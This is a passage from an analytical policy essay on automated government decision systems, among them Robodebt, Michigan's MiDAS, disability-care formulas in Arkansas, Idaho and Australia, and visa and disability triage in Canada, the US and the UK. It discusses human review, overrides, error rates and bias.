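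Another automated system partly supports his view. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported in October that some of Australia's most severe automated welfare penalties were about to resume. The government had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of faulty software and failures to apply social security policy. The responsible department said it was making the necessary software changes and improving training. Welfare advocates replied that it had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions.

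### Would a human in the loop have prevented Robodebt?

Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, summed up the key message of the commission's report as "There should have been a human in the loop". The old process partly supports this, because an officer who asked Ben's employer for dates would have learned that he stopped work halfway through the year and would have closed the file.

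Real checks would also have limited the damage by making the scheme slower and more expensive. If each file took an officer two hours, checking 20,000 a week would have required more than 1,000 full-time staff. The government might have gone back to checking only the files most likely to reveal overpayments. The commission suspected that officers' earlier reviews of those files had already recovered most of the overpayments for the years in question.

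In 2015, before the online system was ready, DHS staff ran a pilot and then a manual program, and both also relied on the tax office's figures to raise a debt when someone didn't respond. The online system later worked so badly that DHS brought in large numbers of temporary staff to deal with inquiries, but the averaging continued. An officer told to check Ben's debt under the department's rules would have divided A$26,000 by 26, got A$1,000 and confirmed that he owed A$5,525, because the check covered only the arithmetic, which was correct.

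A human reviewer would have prevented these debts only if they had been free to reject averaging or required to find out what the recipient actually earned. Either would have meant changing the method. Taylor understood the problem and told the head of the department, but she had no power to stop the scheme.

The commission's recommendations are broader than Sun's summary. Several would make it harder to hide a legal problem from Cabinet, for example by requiring a new proposal to state whether it needs a change in the law and to include any legal advice on that point. Others would require a department to finalize draft legal advice or record why it had not, and would require important tribunal rulings to be published. These measures could stop an unlawful method before any officer had to apply it.

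### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. For almost two years, the system could issue a fraud finding without an employee looking at the case. It also applied fixed rules, comparing what claimants had reported with records from employers and other sources.

One of its rules closely resembled Australia's averaging. Employers report wages by the quarter, and the software could spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose a claimant earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job, and truthfully reports no earnings for the next eight. The software assigns her $500 for every week, so she appears to have hidden income in each of the last eight, and the system treats this as a sign of fraud.

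Fraud requires intent, and wage records can't show what someone meant to do. Through MiDAS, the agency tried to establish intent with a multiple-choice questionnaire. It included questions about whether the person had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. Claimants had ten days to answer. If they missed the deadline or gave certain answers, MiDAS issued a finding of fraud. The agency often posted the questionnaire to an online account that people had stopped using once their benefits ended. Many claimants learned of the accusation only after their time to appeal had run out, when the state took their tax refund or part of their wages.

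Robodebt's penalty was 10 percent, while Michigan's could be four times the amount the state demanded back. If Dana had received $300 a week for eight weeks, the state would demand the $2,400 back plus a $9,600 penalty, a total of $12,000, and then charge 12 percent interest a year.

The agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings in 2015, after claimants and their advocates sued. It later reviewed its past findings and refunded about $21 million. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* that people could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. That October the state agreed to a $20 million settlement covering about 3,000 people whose money it had seized.

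### Findings in which staff took part

Michigan's review of MiDAS separated findings that the software made alone from those in which an employee had some part, a breakdown that is not available for Robodebt.

| | Software alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share that the state found to be wrong | 85% | 44% |
| Wrong findings (approximate) | 34,000 | 10,000 |

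The 93 percent figure that critics often quote comes from an earlier stage of the review, which covered 22,427 automated findings. In both stages, a "wrong" finding means the state could not support the accusation of fraud. Some people in these cases may still have received money by mistake and owed it back without the penalty.

Findings with staff involvement were wrong about half as often as those without it, but staff involvement may not explain the whole difference, because cases were not assigned at random. If employees mostly handled people who had answered the questionnaire, for instance, they had information that the software lacked in the other cases, and the people who never replied may have differed in other ways.

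Even if staff involvement explains the whole difference, it was a poor safeguard. If employees had taken part in all 40,195 automated findings and been wrong 44 percent of the time, the state would still have falsely accused nearly 18,000 people. "Some involvement" could also mean anything from telephoning the claimant to glancing at the software's conclusion and approving it. Such a glance is only a nominal review, because an employee who sees only the spread-out wages has no more evidence of intent than the software had.

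Allegheny's screeners could catch bad scores because they had other information about the family. Someone reviewing a fraud finding could get comparable information by asking the employer for week-by-week wages and asking the claimant what happened. Michigan has since changed its law so that a mismatch found by a computer is not enough to establish fraud. An employee must examine the facts and independently decide that the person acted intentionally. How much this protects someone like Dana depends on whether the employee contacts her or only rereads the records that made her look guilty.

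## Formulas that set a person's care: explanation, override and appeal

A formula that sets how many hours of help a disabled person gets with washing, dressing and eating is harder to dispute than a Robodebt debt was. Payslips could show that a debt was wrong, but no document can show how many hours of help a person needs. Arkansas and Idaho have used such formulas for disabled people, and Australia has used one for older people living at home since November 2025.

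A decision is contestable if the person it affects can learn the grounds for it, dispute them and have someone change the result. An agency might use the word "review" for an explanation, a second run of the same formula, or a fresh decision by a person.

Take Joan, an invented 84-year-old who lives alone. An assessor answers a set of questions about her, and a formula gives her 10 hours of help a week. Joan might learn from an explanation that her hours were based on daily visits from her daughter. If her daughter moved away in March, the assessor can correct that answer and run the formula again, and Joan may get more hours. But suppose every answer is right, and Joan has recently started letting strangers into the house, which none of the questions covers. Running the formula again will still give her 10 hours. Only someone with authority to override it can take the strangers into account.

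| What went wrong | Running the formula again | A fresh decision by a person |
|---|---|---|
| An answer about Joan is wrong | Fixes the problem, once someone corrects the answer | Can fix the problem |
| The formula leaves out something important about Joan | Gives the same result | Can fix the problem |
| The software has a coding error, or its designers used bad data | Gives the same result | Can fix Joan's hours, but not anyone else's |

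The explanation doesn't change Joan's hours by itself. Without it, though, she would have to guess which of these problems she has.

### Arkansas: a formula replaces the nurses' judgment

Nurses in Arkansas used to decide how many hours of help disabled people on Medicaid should get at home. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services switched to a formula. A nurse still asked each person questions, but software used the answers to sort people into groups, and each person's group determined their hours. The software applied fixed rules and did not use machine learning.

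Several people with profound physical disabilities sued, saying that the switch had cut their hours of care by an average of 43 percent. That average covers only the people who sued, who had probably lost more than most. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order in their favor.

The lawsuits also forced the state to show how the formula worked. Testimony revealed that the software did not account properly for cerebral palsy, an error that affected hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. The software also mishandled diabetes. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who led the case, has described an amputee who was scored as having no foot problems because the foot was missing.

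An ordinary appeal would probably not have exposed the cerebral palsy error. Each person could see only their own result, and a nurse who repeated the assessment would have entered the same diagnosis into the same faulty software. Lawyers found the pattern only because they had several clients and the power to question the people who built the system.

In May 2018 a county judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the state from using the formula because the state's public notice had not disclosed the specific nature and significance of the change in method, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. By then the state had used the formula for two years in a program that served about 8,800 people (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Judge*, 2018).

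The ruling concerned how Arkansas had adopted the formula and did not decide whether the formula gave people the right hours. The department responded with an emergency rule that let it keep using the formula. Griffen held the department in contempt, but the state Supreme Court overturned the contempt order by five votes to two, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Justices overturn contempt of court order* reports. The justices found that adopting the emergency rule was exactly what Griffen's earlier order had required.

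The state also could not simply go back to relying on the nurses' judgment, which the formula had replaced. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid wrote that it "would not approve a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. A different authority had ruled out the formula, at least until the state adopted it properly.

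Arkansas later moved to a different algorithm, also based on a questionnaire, and the next dispute was over whether care should continue during an appeal. KHOZ's *Lawsuit for in-home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues* describes the case of a woman named Elder, who had received care since 2015. After a new assessment, the department told her on March 15, 2019 that it would end her participation. It did so on March 25, the day it received her appeal. She argued in her lawsuit that federal rules required the state to continue her care until it decided the appeal.

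Someone who can't dress without help may not be able to wait months for even a fair hearing. In 2023 the Arkansas Department of Human Services agreed to pay $460,000 and change its procedures to settle a suit by three disabled people over cuts and terminations of in-home care, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023).

### Idaho: when the formula itself is unconstitutional

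Idaho gives adults with developmental disabilities an annual Medicaid budget for support. An assessor completes a questionnaire about what the person can do, and a formula turns the answers into a dollar amount. In 2011 many people's budgets fell. The state's notices gave the new figure without adequately explaining the reduction, and when families asked how the formula worked, the state called it a trade secret.

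The American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho brought a class action, *K.W. v. Armstrong*. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order that protected people's budgets until the state sent them proper notices. A notice had to give the reasons for a cut, because without them a person can't decide whether to appeal or what evidence to bring.

In March 2016 the federal district court went further and found that the formula itself violated the constitutional right to due process, because the state had built it on unreliable data and it produced arbitrary results. Richard Eppink, the lawyer who led the case, has said the state threw out about two-thirds of its records because of errors before fitting the formula to the rest. He has also said the state's own testing found differences between regions that nobody could explain.

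The court told Idaho to improve its notices and test the formula regularly. It also wanted people to have suitable help with their appeals, since many members of the class could not realistically handle one alone. In a settlement the following year, the state agreed to develop a new system and to protect existing budgets in the meantime.

The Idaho court therefore addressed the reliability of the formula itself, which the Arkansas ruling did not. With better notices alone, people would have learned how their budgets were set, but a bad formula would still have set them. The court allowed the state to keep using a formula rather than return to professional judgment, provided the formula was reliable and people could effectively challenge their budgets.

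### How Australia's tool turns answers into money

Australia's Support at Home program pays for help such as cleaning, nursing and personal care for older people. It has eight ongoing funding levels, worth roughly A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year. An assessor visits the person and fills in the Integrated Assessment Tool, using whichever of its 11 clinical questionnaires seem relevant. Software then calculates the person's level, and a separate algorithm sets their priority for funding.

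The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), internal papers released under freedom of information law, describes three steps in calculating the level. The algorithm starts with what the person can do. It then accounts for how well their needs are already being met, so Joan might score lower because of her daughter's visits. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors", complications that make a person's care harder than that of someone with similar abilities and help.

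The Aged Care Rules, which have legal force, set out the first two steps but omit the regression equations that weight each factor in the third. One official argued in an internal email that the algorithm is not a black box, because independent experts could examine it. That is true of the software, but it doesn't help Joan much unless someone has given the equations to an expert she can consult.

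The department says the tool isn't artificial intelligence, according to HelloCare (2025), and the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* calls it a rules-based algorithm. People have much the same difficulty challenging it whether or not it counts as artificial intelligence.

### Who can change the level?

HelloCare reports that as late as May 2025, official guidance let assessors accept or adjust the tool's result. Since the new Aged Care Act took effect on November 1, assessors must accept the level the tool gives for ongoing support at home. The screen still has an override function, but assessors can use it only for things like end-of-life care or a move into a nursing home. They must give a reason, and the department monitors its use. Overrides aren't available for First Nations people either, although assessors can choose culturally appropriate questionnaires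 for them.

An official called a delegate still formally approves the level, but the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing told assessment organizations that the Rules do not let the delegate approve a level different from the tool's result. The delegate has less freedom than Allegheny's supervisors, who can stop an investigation that their tool recommends by default.

In a Senate hearing covered by The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for. The department answers in its internal talking points that they use clinical judgment to complete the tool. This is partly right, because deciding whether Joan can cook safely takes skill. But an assessor who thinks the level is too low could also change a borderline answer, as a Spanish officer could on VioGén's form. Nobody has shown that assessors do this,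 but if they do, the ban has moved their discretion into the answers, where no one records the reason for it.

A person who disagrees has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider. Kate Chaney, who later introduced the bill on automated decisions, argued in The New Daily's *We said ‘never again’ after Robodebt* that a reviewer in the department or at the Administrative Review Tribunal can only order another assessment, after which the system decides again. The department's papers confirm the right to reconsideration but do not specify what a reviewer may order.

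Chaney may overstate the legal limit but be right about its effect. Australian tribunals can normally replace a decision with their own, but they have to apply the same law as the original official. If the department reads the Rules correctly, a tribunal could find that the assessor recorded something wrongly, and Joan would then be entitled to have the formula rerun with the correction. But the tribunal could not make its own judgment of her needs and give her a higher level because she lets strangers in.

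Another assessment could also take a long time. The Australian National Audit Office counted about 113,150 people waiting for an assessment in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days outside hospitals.

### What the evidence says about the tool's accuracy

The department's main evidence is a trial that began in April 2023, in which assessors completed 22,002 assessments. The department hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to review the data. The reviewers mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would operate alongside human funding decisions. They said that judging whether the system could replace a human decision-maker was outside their scope, and that it would be prudent to run it for a while before it affected anyone's funding. The review therefore can't support the department's later choice to remove the human decision.

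The trial also produced little data on depression and incontinence. Fewer than 3 percent of participants, or about 660 people, completed the questionnaires on these conditions. The reviewers thought this was probably because most people didn't need them, but it still leaves few cases for estimating how much these conditions add to a person's needs.

According to the Aged Care Guide, a Senate hearing revealed that the algorithm was not trialled before its rollout. The 2023 trial tested the questions, and the department used the data to develop the algorithm, so this only seems to contradict the department's account. The department also says that more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 informed later changes. The Commonwealth Ombudsman replied that these exercises involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override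 for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

Critics of the tool have mostly offered examples of errors rather than measurements of how often they occur. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, has collected over 150 cases of people it says received incorrect results. With hundreds of thousands of assessments a year, 150 mistakes could mean that the tool is very accurate or that most mistakes are never reported to Ageing Australia. Providers also have a financial interest in the results, since they earn more when their clients have larger budgets.

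Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* argues that each of the 11 questionnaires has its own error rate and that these errors compound. They might, but independent errors can also partly cancel out. Its more serious objection is that no studies show how well the tool's results predict the services people go on to need or how they fare. The evidence so far does not show whether the tool is better or worse than the assessors were.

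### Where the reforms stood in late 2026

In April, the Australian Human Rights Commission called for human oversight as the Ombudsman began to investigate (*Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). In June, the health minister announced a three-month review of the tool, but it would not consider whether people should be able to overrule the tool's result (Egan, *Human oversight not part of IAT review*, 2026). The government has committed A$18.1 million to reviewing and refining the algorithm (The Medical Republic, *DoHDA to spend $18m on review of controversial assessment algorithm*).

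By early July the Senate had passed a bill to restore overrides, though the governing Labor Party voted against it. The bill would let qualified assessors change a result when they think the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, reports that after the vote the aged care minister promised the government's own form of human oversight for contested results.

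The Ombudsman found on October 26 that the department had administered the system unreasonably, EconoTimes reports. Assessors still had no legal authority to replace a result, even one they thought clinically inappropriate. The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with the Robodebt royal commission's two recommendations on automation. The department had published information about the algorithm on October 6, but it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce a person's result.

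The investigation found that people could not properly understand a result or get a human to change it. It did not test whether the results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong, so it doesn't settle the argument about accuracy.

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due to report in the first half of that year. How much the new route helps will depend on what counts as exceptional, and on whether the reviewer can choose a different level or only ask for the formula to be run again.

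### Do overrides reward people who complain?

The department bans overrides on the grounds that people with similar needs should get the same funding. Critics tend to underrate this argument. Funding for aged care is limited, so if an assessor can raise Joan's level, the increases may go to people who argue well or have a lawyer in the family, and someone equally frail who doesn't like to make a fuss will get less. Discretion has a poor record on this. The Boston housing staff whom Lipsky described used theirs to help favored applicants, and American disability judges differ widely in how often they approve similar claims.

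But a formula can be consistent without being fair. Arkansas's software made the same mistake about everyone with cerebral palsy. Idaho's was not even consistent, if Eppink is right about the regional differences.

Banning overrides still leaves assertive people with other advantages. The formula's result depends on what the assessor writes down, which depends partly on how well the person describes their worst days. In Spain, one woman's VioGén rating rose to extreme after a specialist lawyer helped her, even though officers used a standard form. Someone also has to request a reconsideration within 28 days, which favors the same people that overrides would.

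None of the three cases shows how large these advantages are, or whether overrides increase them. Australia's department might be able to find out, because assessors could adjust results until November 2025. If it kept records of those adjustments, it could compare people with the same answers and see whether assessors more often raised the level for those who lived in wealthier areas or had a relative in the room.

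Suppose a formula gives 100 people too little care. Thirty of them complain, and reviewers correctly give all 30 more. The other 70 still get too little, so people with the same needs now get different amounts of care. Banning overrides would treat all 100 alike, but they would all get too little. It would be better to use the 30 complaints to find the other 70. If 20 of the people who complained have the same diagnosis, the agency can look up everyone else who has it, correct their care and fix the formula. Australia missed this chance with Robodebt when it treated its tribunal defeats as one-off cases.

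An agency can also look for errors among people who never complain by having a second assessor visit a random sample without knowing the formula's result. If the two assessors often disagree about the same person, the department's worry about consistency is justified. If they mostly agree with each other but disagree with the formula, the formula probably needs to change. The bail judges who did worse than their algorithm are a reason to run this test before giving every assessor full discretion, but the agency doesn't need to wait for the results before letting someone correct a level that is plainly wrong.

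## Automating approvals and leaving refusals to officials: visas and disability benefits

Robodebt's software raised debts and Arkansas's formula cut people's care without an official deciding that each case called for it. An agency can avoid this and keep much of the speed by letting software approve clear cases or move them to the front of the line, but allowing only officials to refuse a case. Canada handles visitor visas roughly this way, and the US Social Security Administration (SSA) uses a more cautious version for disability claims. A British visa tool also left refusals to officials, but it labeled some applicants as high risk, and the government withdrew it in 2020 after a legal challenge.

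### Why approvals need fewer checks

Checking an application takes staff time and is worthwhile only if it prevents enough harm. Suppose a check costs $20 and always catches a mistake, and that wrongly issuing a visitor visa does $1,000 of harm on average. The office should check an application only if there is more than a 2 percent chance that the applicant doesn't qualify, because 2 percent of $1,000 is $20.

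A wrongful refusal may do more harm, say $5,000 worth, if the applicant loses the fee and misses a daughter's wedding. By the same arithmetic, the office should refuse without a check only when the chance that the applicant qualifies is below 0.4 percent. Software can rarely establish that the chance is so low. These dollar figures are invented, and nobody can put an exact price on a missed wedding, but refusing requires more certainty than approving whenever a wrongful refusal does more harm than a wrongful approval.

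Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications, 1,000 of them from people who don't qualify. Officers spend 30 minutes on each application. The office then installs software that fast-tracks 6,000 applications, 1 percent of them by mistake. Officers still spend 5 minutes on a security check for each fast-tracked application, and they give a random tenth of these applications the full 30 minutes.

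| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hours spent on the 6,000 clear applications | 3,000 | 750 |
| Hours available for the other 4,000 | 2,000 | 4,250 |
| Minutes available for each of the other 4,000 | 30 | 64 |

The software makes 60 mistakes, and the random check catches about six. At worst, the office issues 54 visas that officers would have refused. In return, nearly 6,000 people get a quick answer, and officers have twice as long for each harder case. If the extra time cuts the share of qualified people they wrongly refuse in the harder cases from 6 percent to 3, about 92 more people get the visas they qualify for.

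The outcome for those 92 people depends on how managers use the 2,250 hours. An office that uses them to cut staff will issue the same 54 visas by mistake and refuse people as hastily as before.

The office also needs the random check because people who wrongly get a visa, like people who are overpaid benefits, rarely report the mistake.

### How Canada sorts visitor visas

The Canadian system began as a 2018 pilot on online applications from China, according to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*. By 2020 the department had three such systems, including one for India (Nalbandian, 2021, *Using Machine Learning to Triage Canada's Temporary Resident Visa Applications*). In January 2022 it extended them to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada.

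An officer considering a visitor visa application decides whether the person meets the requirements for a visit (eligibility) and whether anything, such as a criminal record, bars them from the country (admissibility). The software deals only with eligibility. According to the Institute on Governance's *Towards a Considered Use of AI Technologies in Government* (2023), the developers trained a model on officers' past decisions so that it could recognize routine applications. The department attributes the resulting rules to officers and "advanced analytics", which here includes machine learning. Routine applications include those from certain people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past 10 years, according to *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for members of Parliament.

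If an application fits the rules, the software approves its eligibility, and an officer assesses admissibility and makes the final decision. The software sorts the remaining applications by complexity and assigns them to officers, who make every decision on them. The department's *Advanced data analytics to help IRCC officers sort and process temporary resident visa applications* (2022) states that the system "never refuses or recommends refusing applications".

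Canada automates more in lower-stakes or urgent programs. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two programs in which software can give final approval in some cases. One is the electronic travel authorization, a light check on many visitors who don't need a visa, and the other is a temporary scheme for Ukrainians. Both use rules that officers wrote, not models trained on past decisions.

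The triage model is easy to confuse with Chinook, another program that visa officers use. Chinook puts information from applications into one spreadsheet so that officers can read it faster. The department says this kind of processing aid does not sort applications or recommend decisions. A complaint that an officer skimmed a spreadsheet and refused someone too quickly is therefore about Chinook and the officer, not the triage model.

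### What Canada's checks can detect

Every day, officers receive 10 percent of the applications that the model has found eligible, without knowing what the model decided. The department compares their decisions with the model's and aims for 99 percent agreement. The Institute on Governance reports that the model met this target from the start of the pilot until February 19, 2020.

This is a much better check than counting overrides, because officers who don't know the model's answer can't go along with it. But the reported results end almost two years before the department extended the system to every country, and a model that works for applications from China and India might do worse on those from elsewhere. The check also can't detect mistakes that officers and the model share, because it measures only whether they agree. The model learned from officers, so if they approve some kinds of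 application too readily, it will too.

The check also covers only applications that the model approved, so it can't find people whom the model should have fast-tracked but didn't. The department could look for them by asking officers to mark which of the files they review turn out to be routine, then comparing how often this happens for different nationalities.

The department says it has processed routine applications 87 percent faster since 2020. This could mean that a 30-day process now takes about 4 days (87 percent less time) or 16 days (87 percent more applications in the same time). Either would be a real improvement for these applicants. But the figure covers only routine applications, so it doesn't show whether officers spent the time saved on harder cases.

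The department's impact assessment rated the system at level 2, or "moderate" impact, under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, Canada's federal rules for such tools. The department published the assessment on January 21, 2022, three days before it announced the expansion, according to its reply to a parliamentary question, *Q-1772* (2023). The record for the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* includes an outside review by the National Research Council, a government research body. The council wrote the review in 2018, before the directive existed, and the review doesn't cover everything the directive requires.

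Outsiders still can't see the rules that decide which applications count as routine. The department says secrecy protects the integrity of the immigration system. This argument is stronger for automated approvals than for automated refusals, because someone who knew the rules could write an application that avoids a full review. But secrecy also prevents immigration lawyers from checking the rules for discrimination, which critics suspect the model has learned from past decisions. An independent auditor could test for this without publishing the rules.

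Access-to-information requests and Federal Court lawsuits have revealed some details of how the department uses the system. But a refused applicant may have trouble challenging the model itself, because an officer refused the application and gave the reasons, and the model's only visible role was to leave the application out of the fast track.

### America's fast track for disability claims

The Social Security Administration's (SSA's) Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) program speeds up claims but doesn't approve any part of them. SSA pays benefits to people whose disabilities keep them from working, and state offices make the initial medical decisions. Koudou and Dely (2022), in *Quick Disability Determination Cases*, explain that a model scores each electronic application and flags those that are very likely to succeed and whose medical evidence should be easy to get. SSA bases the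 scores on forms filled in by millions of earlier applicants.

A flagged claim goes to an experienced examiner within one working day of reaching the state office. The examiner applies the same definition of disability as in any other case. The Social Security Administration's *Quick Disability Determinations* (2007), the regulation that set up the process, requires examiners to send any claim they can't approve in full through the ordinary procedure, so a mistaken flag does the claimant very little harm.

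The Social Security Administration (SSA) applied the same principle to its staff in 2010, when it let examiners approve flagged claims without a medical consultant, but only if the decision was fully favorable. That power had ended by November 2018, when SSA was instructing examiners in *Making the Determination in Compassionate Allowances (CAL) or Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)* (2018) to send a consultant the evidence even when it supported approval.

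Under the same instructions, staff must remove the flag if they deny every claim in a case. Anyone evaluating the model needs to count those cases too, because nearly every prediction will look right among the cases that still have the flag.

From 2015 to 2020, SSA flagged 6 to 7 percent of cases each year. State offices took a median of 13 or 14 days to decide these cases, compared with 83 to 100 days for the rest. The fast track probably accounts for only part of this difference, because the model picks claims with strong, easily available evidence, and many of those would have been quicker anyway.

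Speed matters because many of these claimants are dying. Among adults who applied in fiscal year 2015 and won benefits, 32 percent of those with flagged cases died within a year of applying, compared with 4.5 percent of the others. The median wait that year was 71 days shorter for flagged cases than for others. If the deaths among flagged claimants were spread evenly over the year, about 6 in every 100 would die during an extra 71 days of waiting.

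The program has been national since February 2008. SSA says in *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)* that it continues to refine the model to reflect recent applicants. It has carefully raised the program's target from 3.8 percent of cases in fiscal 2009 to 6.5 percent in 2015.

Staff can remove a flag from a case but can't add one, according to *Compassionate Allowances (CAL) and Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Fast-Track Processes* (2023). An examiner who spots an obvious case that the model missed can use another fast track, Compassionate Allowances, if the applicant's condition is on a published list. Software searches applications for the names of those conditions, but staff can also add a case by hand. SSA added 14 conditions to the list in 2026, according to CBS News' *Social Security adds 14 health conditions to fast-track disability list*. A simple list can thus make up for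 some of the model's mistakes, at least for people with a listed condition.

### Britain's red, amber and green ratings

From 2015, the UK Home Office used its streaming tool to grade every application for an entry visa as green (low risk), amber (medium risk) or red (high risk). An official then decided the application, so the Home Office could also say that no computer had refused anyone. The tool differed from the other two systems in what happened to people who did not get a favorable result from the software.

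| | Cases the software favors | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian visitor visas | Software approves eligibility and an officer decides the rest | An officer decides everything, with files sorted by complexity |
| US disability claims | An experienced examiner gets the claim within one working day | The claim waits in the ordinary queue |
| UK entry visas | Green rating | Amber or red rating |

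Nationality was a significant factor in the ratings, and in many cases the main one, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020). Still We Rise's *We won! Home Office to stop using racist visa algorithm* (2020), an account by campaigners, describes a set of "suspect" nationalities and says that the color rating played a major role in the outcome. The campaigners, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the digital rights group Foxglove, argued in a legal challenge that the tool broke equality law.

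They also objected that the tool's ratings could reinforce themselves. It counted refusals as adverse events, which affected later ratings. Suppose two countries each send 1,000 applicants who are equally likely to obey the rules. One year, officers happen to refuse 120 from the first country and 80 from the second. The tool then gives the first country more red ratings. Officers treat red files with more suspicion, and the next year they refuse 180 people from that country. Its applicants now look more than twice as risky as the other country's, though they are still equally likely to obey the rules.

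This would happen only if the ratings influenced officers. Foxglove's evidence was that applications rated red succeeded less often than those rated green, which it attributed to confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits existing beliefs. That evidence is weak on its own, because an accurate tool would produce the same gap even if officers ignored its ratings. Foxglove also cited a 2017 report in which the border inspector called the tool a "de facto decision-making tool". The Home Office could have settled the question by hiding the ratings on a random sample of files and comparing refusal rates with those for the other files, much as Canada hides its model's decisions from the officers who check it.

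David Bolt, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, examined the tool again in a report published in February 2020, and his main complaint was about secrecy. In *Inspection report published*, he called on the Home Office to be "more straightforward and more transparent", including about how well it was performing. Civil Service World's *Being cryptic about visa decisions fuels concerns about bias and poor practice* describes his finding that the department was reluctant to publish how it made decisions. People have little reason to believe that the ratings are harmless if the department won't explain them.

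The Home Office stopped using the tool on August 7, 2020, before a court could rule on whether its ratings were unlawful. According to Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*, government lawyers wrote that the department would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality in the redesign, but did not accept the campaigners' allegations.

The Home Office still had to sort applications, so it introduced an "interim workflow routing solution" the same year. EIN, a British immigration law service, reports that the unit responsible for visit visas had about 1,400 staff and processed 1.29 million applications in the first nine months of 2022. That is more than 900 for each employee, including those who don't make decisions.

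### People who are seldom fast-tracked

Delay can do as much harm as refusal. A visa to attend a wedding is useless if it arrives afterwards, and the applicant has no refusal to appeal.

How much longer other people wait depends on how many cases are moved ahead of theirs and whether the fast track saves any work. Suppose every claim takes 100 days, and an agency moves 7 percent of claims to the front, where they take 13 days. If all claims need equal work and the staff do no more than before, the average wait stays at 100 days, so the other 93 percent wait about 107 days. The extra week may be justified if it helps people who are dying. If the agency instead moves 60 percent to the front, the other 40 percent wait about 230 days.

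SSA's fast track is therefore small enough to do little harm to other claimants, who already wait a long time. The average wait for an initial disability decision was over 230 days in 2025. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) reports that the average fell by 40 days, or 17 percent, between fiscal 2024 and 2026, which implies about 195 days in 2026. Canada speeds up applications partly by reducing officers' work, so other applicants there need not wait longer if officers spend the saved time on their cases.

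The extra waiting can also fall mostly on certain groups. If Canada has seldom given visas to people from a particular country, few of them can benefit from a rule that favors past visitors. Someone with a good application may still wait longer because officers were strict with earlier applicants from the same country ten years ago.

SSA commissioned the consulting firm Abt Associates to study whether its model was biased by race, ethnicity, sex, age or medical condition. The researchers found that the model flagged some groups more often than others but couldn't establish whether this reflected bias. SSA's *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Bias Investigation Project* reports that they concluded the fast-track process was not the source of the differences, because it begins only after the claimant has completed an application.

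The differences can still do harm, even if that conclusion is right about where they begin. SSA's instructions to its local offices, *Processing Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Cases* (2024), warn that the model needs complete information about a person's conditions, doctors, tests and medications, and tell staff to be careful with abbreviations. A very sick person who fills in the form badly may therefore miss the fast track. Claimants are unlikely to notice, because staff don't tell people that the model has selected them unless they ask. SSA could reduce the problem by having staff complete vague forms before the model scores them.

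### When officers notice what is missing

Canada's immigration department says officers must never let triage results determine their decisions. But when a file arrives without an eligibility approval, the officer can still infer that the automated system did not approve it.

In the example of 10,000 applications, 1,000 applicants didn't qualify. After the software fast-tracks 6,000 applications, 940 of those unqualified applicants are among the remaining 4,000, where they make up nearly one in four. An officer who reviews only these files will see a much higher share of bad applications than before and may become more suspicious of everyone. Some extra caution is reasonable because these applications are riskier on average, but about three-quarters of them still deserve approval.

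The officer can also count the same fact twice. Sam, a hypothetical applicant, has never traveled abroad, so the software doesn't fast-track him. His lack of travel also gives the officer a slight doubt. The officer then sees that the software didn't approve Sam's eligibility and treats this as a second reason for doubt, although it may have the same cause as the first.

Canada's daily check partly remedies this by sending some routine applications to officers without the model's decision. An officer who receives a file without an approval therefore can't be sure that it is one the model didn't approve. In the example, 600 of the 4,600 files that get a full review would be routine. The British department that runs Universal Credit similarly mixes control cases with those its fraud model has flagged. Sorting the harder files by complexity could undo some of this benefit if officers learn that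 the files marked most complex are usually refused.

### Approvals that can hurt someone

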